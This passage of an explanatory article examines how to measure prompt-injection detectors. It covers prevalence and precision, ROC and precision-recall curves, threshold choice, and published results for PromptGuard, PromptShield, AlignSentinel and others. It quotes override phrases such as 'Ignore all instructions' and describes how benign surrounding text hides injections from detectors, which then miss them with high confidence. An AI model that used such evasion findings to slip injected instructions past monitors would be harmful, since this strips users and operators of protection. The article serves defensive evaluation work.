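In the invented site's test, one comment in ten is an attack, and 90.6% of the comments the filter flags are attacks. Suppose the site starts using the filter and only one comment in 1,000 is an attack. Just 8% of the flagged comments would then be attacks, even if the filter's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

### How prevalence changes precision

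Precision follows from three numbers: recall r, the false-positive rate f and the prevalence π, which is the share of texts that are attacks. Out of N texts, πN are attacks and (1 − π)N are benign. The detector flags rπN of the attacks and f(1 − π)N of the benign texts. Precision is the attacks' share of all the flagged texts, so N cancels out:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

The table applies this to a million comments, using the invented filter's recall of 0.866 and false-positive rate of 0.01.

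| Prevalence (invented data) | Attacks flagged | Benign comments flagged | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 86,600 | 9,000 | 90.6% | 0.937 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,660 | 9,900 | 46.7% | 0.800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 866 | 9,990 | 8.0% | 0.570 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.506 |

As attacks become rarer, the filter has fewer to find, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. Precision therefore falls, and macro-F1 falls with it, even though the filter hasn't changed.

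In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that false alarms limit how useful an intrusion detector can be more than missed break-ins do, because break-ins are such a small share of a computer system's activity. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates without considering how rare attacks are.

Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate that a detector needs to reach a precision of p:

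f = [rπ / (1 − π)] × [(1 − p) / p]

If one comment in 1,000 is an attack, the invented filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.087%, or one false alarm per 1,150 benign comments, for half of its flags to be correct. Its actual rate is more than 11 times as high. Better recall wouldn't help much, because catching every attack at the current false-positive rate would raise precision only from 8.0% to 9.1%.

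Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes many benign texts. The test has 9,000 benign comments, so a rate of 0.087% means about eight false alarms. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.18%, which corresponds to a precision from 69% down to 33%.

The share of comments that the filter flags doesn't reveal the prevalence either. With one attack in 1,000 comments, the filter flags 1.09% of them, and with no attacks it flags 1.00%. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate would hide that difference.

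### Recall at very low false-positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a detector for injected instructions with the rarity of attacks in mind. They point out that how common attacks are depends on where the detector is used. An application developer might use it only on prompts that contain outside data, but a model provider would also have to screen ordinary chats, in which users have little reason to attack themselves.

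The detector's training set had about 20,000 texts, half of them injections, and its evaluation set had about 24,000 texts from other datasets. The evaluation injections also used new phrases, such as "Oh, never mind" instead of "Ignore all instructions". But most of the attack techniques were the same, so the evaluation tested the detector on new sources rather than on held-out attack families.

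The first two columns below give the published results for the detector's best version, built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The other columns show what those rates would mean for a million texts that include 1,000 attacks.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
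| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

Even at the strictest setting, half of the flags would be wrong, and the detector would miss more than half of the attacks. The results may also be slightly optimistic because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the evaluation data. They acknowledge that they should have used the validation data. They also accepted any false-positive rate within a quarter of the target. At a rate of 0.05%, at most about 12 benign texts in the whole evaluation can have scored above the threshold, so a few unusual texts could shift the threshold.

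Some detectors can't reach such low false-positive rates. When Jacob and colleagues built their detector on the smaller model DeBERTa, no threshold below the maximum score brought the false-positive rate down to 0.05%, so they recorded a recall of zero. This can happen when too many benign texts score at or very near the maximum.

The older detectors did much worse on this test. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign texts at its default threshold of 0.5. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to about 1%, and recall fell to 12.8%. PromptGuard's developers had reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on their own data.

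### Two curves from the same scores

An operating point describes a detector at one threshold. To show every threshold, evaluators lower it step by step, so that the detector flags one more text each time, and plot the results. The next table shows these steps for the seven invented comments from the explanation of AUC.

| Lowest score flagged (invented data) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
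|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (attack) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 (attack) | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 (benign) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 (benign) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 (attack) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 (benign) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 (benign) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the recall column against the false-positive column and never falls as the threshold drops. The area under it is the AUC, which is 0.83 here. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall and can go up and down. Average precision, a common summary of the area under this curve, is the mean of the precision at each threshold where the detector catches a new attack. Here it is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.60)/3, or 0.87.

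If the test contained 100 copies of each benign comment, the ROC curve and the AUC would stay the same, because the same share of benign comments would score above each threshold. But reaching the third attack would mean flagging 200 benign comments instead of two, so precision at that point would fall from 0.60 to 0.015, and average precision from 0.87 to 0.67. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows the same effect with theoretical score distributions, where precision drops as positives become rarer while recall stays similar.

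A ROC curve can therefore look excellent even when most of a detector's flags are wrong. False-positive rates of 0.01 and 0.001 are almost in the same place on an axis that runs from 0 to 1. Yet with one attack in 1,000 and the same recall, the invented filter's precision would be 8% at the first rate and 46% at the second. A precision-recall curve shows this difference, but only for the prevalence of attacks in the test set.

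*The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that, on a fixed test set, every point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other as long as recall isn't zero, because both points come from the same confusion matrix.

They also proved that if one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. The areas under the two types of curve then rank the detectors in the same order. If the curves cross, the areas can rank the detectors differently, and the precision-recall area favours the detector that does better at low false-positive rates, as *Resolving power* (2023) explains.

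### The dispute over precision-recall area

Researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare classes. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision alongside ROC AUC because a model can have a high ROC AUC and still be wrong about most of the patients it ranks highest. *CODE-II* (2025), a study of heart recordings, suggests comparing the precision-recall area with prevalence, which is roughly what random scores would achieve. For a condition found in 5% of recordings, an area of 0.60 is 12 times the random baseline.

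McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. They show that the two areas average the same errors with different weights. Set the threshold at each attack's score in turn, and at each one record the false-positive rate and the share of all texts with higher scores. Then

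ROC area = 1 − the average false-positive rate

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × the average of (false-positive rate / share of texts with higher scores)

Dividing by that share gives more weight to errors at high thresholds, where the detector flags few texts. Suppose a detector ranks ten texts, and the two attacks among them come second and sixth. The AUC is 0.69 and average precision is 0.42. Moving either attack up one place raises the AUC to 0.75. Average precision rises to 0.67 if the first attack moves up, but only to 0.45 if the second does.

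McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice on how harmful each kind of error is instead of on class sizes. They recommend the ROC area if nobody knows how the model will be used, or if misses are much worse than false alarms. They recommend the precision-recall area if false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

They also object that the area under the precision-recall curve can unfairly favour groups with more positives. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, using this area to choose changes to a model mostly helped the first group. In one version, it made the ranking within the second group worse. The results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. If a company runs one detector on several websites, choosing changes this way might improve the detector mainly on the sites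 with the most attacks.

The same study found 424 papers that call the area under the precision-recall curve better than the area under the ROC curve for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. Davis and Goadrich were cited for it 144 times, although they compared the two curves without recommending one area over the other.

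The arguments on both sides are compatible. A low average precision is a sign of false alarms, but average precision isn't always the right score for choosing between detectors. A detector that blocks rare attacks has to work at a high threshold, so the precision-recall area will often suit it better, even by McDermott and colleagues' criteria. However, *Resolving power* points out that the empirical precision-recall curve can be a poor estimate of the true one when the test contains few attacks.

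Neither area shows how many false alarms staff or users will face, a limitation that *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) raises about medical screening. If an operator knows the highest false-positive rate it can accept, recall at that rate is more useful than either area. In Jacob and colleagues' results, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than another detector, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (20.4% against 12.8%). PromptGuard caught more at 0.1%, and InjecGuard caught more at 0.05%.

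### Three ways to choose a threshold

Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data, as *CODE-II* does. That threshold depends on how common attacks are in that data. In the earlier macro-F1 example, lowering the invented filter's threshold reduced missed attacks from 134 to 50 and increased false alarms from 90 to 193. The F1 for attacks rose slightly, from 0.885 to 0.887, so the developers would choose the lower threshold. If only one text in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would cut F1 from 0.15 to 0.08.

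In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the threshold with the best overall F1 was 0.01, but the best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. One dataset with a best threshold of 0.01, BIPIA, is 95% attacks, so flagging every text in it would give an F1 of about 0.98. A threshold chosen on such data would be useless on a site where attacks are rare.

Setting the threshold by a fixed false-positive rate avoids this dependence on prevalence. The operator can work out the rate from the number of false alarms it can handle. If the site receives a million comments a day and its staff can deal with 500 false alarms, the limit is about 0.05%. But this method ignores recall, so the operator might reject a threshold that would catch many more attacks with only a few more false alarms.

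The third method puts a cost on each kind of error. The average cost per text is

(cost of a miss) × π(1 − r) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − π)f

Suppose the invented site receives a million comments a day, including 1,000 attacks, and each false alarm counts as one unit of loss. The table adds a strict threshold whose recall (0.60) and false-positive rate (0.05%) are also invented.

| Threshold (invented data) | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | If a miss costs 100 | If a miss costs 200 |
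|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Strict | 400 | 500 | **8,500** | 40,500 | 80,500 |
| Original | 134 | 9,990 | 12,670 | **23,390** | 36,790 |
| Lowered | 50 | 21,423 | 22,423 | 26,423 | **31,423** |

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than the extra false alarms needed to prevent it. Going from the strict threshold to the original one adds about 36 false alarms for each additional attack caught, and going from the original to the lowered one adds 136. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict threshold is therefore the best choice, and the lowered threshold is worse than having no filter. In the test, where one comment in ten was an attack, going from the original threshold to the lowered one added only 1.2 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

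The site's owners don't need to know exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. In this example, any number between about 36 and 136 leads to the same choice.

### Blocking, human review and logging

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged text. If the site blocks it, an innocent reader loses a comment, and the mistake may go unnoticed. If a moderator reviews it first, the false alarm takes staff time and may delay the comment. If the site publishes the comment and only logs the flag, a false alarm does very little harm, but real attacks are published too.

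Operators can therefore use a different threshold for each action. The invented site might block comments above the strict threshold, send those between the strict and original thresholds to moderators, and log those between the original and lowered thresholds:

| Action (invented data) | Attacks | Benign comments | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| Review | 266 | 9,490 | 2.7% |
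| Log | 84 | 11,433 | 0.7% |

Only one comment in 37 in the review queue is an attack. This share is lower than among all comments above the original threshold because the filter has already blocked the attacks that are easiest to recognise. At 30 seconds per comment, the moderators would spend 81 hours a day finding 266 attacks, and they might start approving comments without reading them properly. An operator should therefore calculate precision separately for the review queue. Much lower precision is acceptable for logging, particularly if staff use the log to investigate an attack they already know about.

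### Operating points in 2026 studies

Published results contain examples of both extremes. Fomin tested two ready-made detectors of prompt injection. Deepset v2 caught 99.8% of harmful requests and at least 96.6% of every other kind of attack in the comparison, but it also flagged 82.4% of benign texts. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 4.2% of benign texts, but it caught 8.0% of indirect injections and none of the harmful requests. (A plain harmful request isn't an injection, so ProtectAI v2 may never have been meant to catch it.)

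If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.12% of Deepset v2's flags on harmful requests would be correct, barely above the 0.1% expected from random flagging. For ProtectAI v2 on indirect injections, the figure would be 0.19%.

Fomin also asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each prompt was safe. Changing only the judge's instructions raised recall on indirect injections from 11% to 93%. The last column of the table below applies the published rates to a prevalence of one attack in 1,000 prompts.

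| Instructions to the judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Asks it to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

The instructions with the highest recall had the lowest precision. The security-analyst version also flagged 91.1% of the benign emails in one dataset, so an email service couldn't use it. Mentioning indirect injection gave higher recall and fewer false alarms than the basic question. A study that tried only one set of instructions could have made the judge look almost useless or very sensitive.

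Comparing detectors fairly requires setting them to the same false-positive rate. Fomin did this with the study's main detector and two Meta products, testing the main detector with each dataset held out in turn.

| Attack | PromptGuard 2, at 0.4% | Fomin's detector, at 0.4% | LlamaGuard, at 3.0% | Fomin's detector, at 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
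| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

On every category except harmful requests, Fomin's detector beats LlamaGuard at a false-positive rate of 3.0% but loses to PromptGuard 2 at 0.4%. At its default threshold, it catches 66.7% of indirect injections, compared with 37.3% for PromptGuard 2, but it also flags 6.8% of benign texts.

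PromptGuard 2 did much worse in the tests that Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AlignSentinel*. Across eight subject areas, its false-positive rate was between 0% and 1%, but it missed 95% to 100% of injections in users' prompts and 70% to 100% of those in tool outputs. A detector that flags almost nothing has a false-positive rate close to zero, so a low rate alone is little evidence that a detector is good.

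The tests were difficult because some of the benign texts also contained instructions. A grammar tool might tell a writing assistant to use the active voice, which helps with the user's task. Jia and colleagues call this an aligned instruction and count an instruction as an attack only if it conflicts with the intended task. Their detector, AlignSentinel, measures how strongly the language model connects words in the text with words in the higher-priority instruction. It had error rates of at most 0.01 in every subject area.

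Those results don't show that AlignSentinel would have high precision if attacks were rare. For injections in users' prompts, each subject area had only about 260 benign test prompts. Even with no false alarms among them, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, precision would be about 8% if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack.

### Fixed thresholds on new attacks

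In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how well a threshold carries over to new attacks by setting each detector to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts from one dataset, then keeping that threshold fixed on other datasets. The "hijacks" in the table are instructions hidden in emails or tables, such as an order to reply only in emoji. The judge is a language model asked whether a text contains an injection. Its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "Yes".

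| Detector | Recall, original dataset | Recall, hijacks | False positives, hijack test | Recall, jailbreaks | False positives, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 45.2% | 30.7% | 39.7% | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 (large) | 46.8% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 99.0% | 16.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (small) | 16.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 91.7% | 19.6% |
| Language-model judge | 68.8% | 19.5% | 0.1% | 91.9% | 8.8% |

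The 1% false-positive rate rarely held on other test sets. On the hijack test, ProtectAI v2 flagged a larger share of the benign documents than of the attacks. Resetting its threshold to flag 1% of the benign documents reduced its recall to 0.7%. Its AUC was only 0.42, so no threshold could have made it a good detector of these attacks.

The judge's AUC on hijacks was 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents. A lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks, so Biswas blames the threshold rather than the judge's ability to tell attacks from benign documents. But an AUC of 0.91 doesn't show how many attacks the judge would have caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

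Part of the problem seems to be that harmless surrounding text can hide an injection. ProtectAI v2 gave a set of harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Length didn't explain the drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text around them but 0.60 with meaningless padding of the same length. All the hijack results come from one collection, with the instruction always at the end, so they may not hold for other injections.

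Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, by averaging 1 minus the score over all missed attacks. The result was at least 0.99 in every test with enough misses to measure it. Biswas acknowledges that the low thresholds guarantee much of this. An attack that PromptGuard 2 misses at a threshold of 0.004 must have a score below 0.004, so the average must be above 0.996. But most missed attacks scored well below the threshold, with average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007.

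Calibration error, a common check of such scores, can hide this problem when attacks are rare. To calculate it, evaluators group texts by score and compare each group's average score with its share of attacks. On one set of harmful injections, the larger PromptGuard 2 had a calibration error of 0.06 over all texts, but 0.91 when Biswas calculated it for the attacks alone. The benign texts, which mostly had low scores, dominated the first figure.

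Biswas ran the injections against two language models with no other defence, and 41% succeeded against one and 43% against the other. Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. For injections and models like these, an operator could therefore estimate the expected damage from a missed attack as about 0.4 times the damage from a successful one.

These confident misses also limit what human review can do. If a detector sends only uncertain cases to reviewers, attacks with scores near zero never reach them. Reviewers can instead check a random sample of the texts the detector let through, but this takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If one comment in 1,000 is an attack, only about one in 7,400 of the comments that the invented filter lets through is a missed attack.
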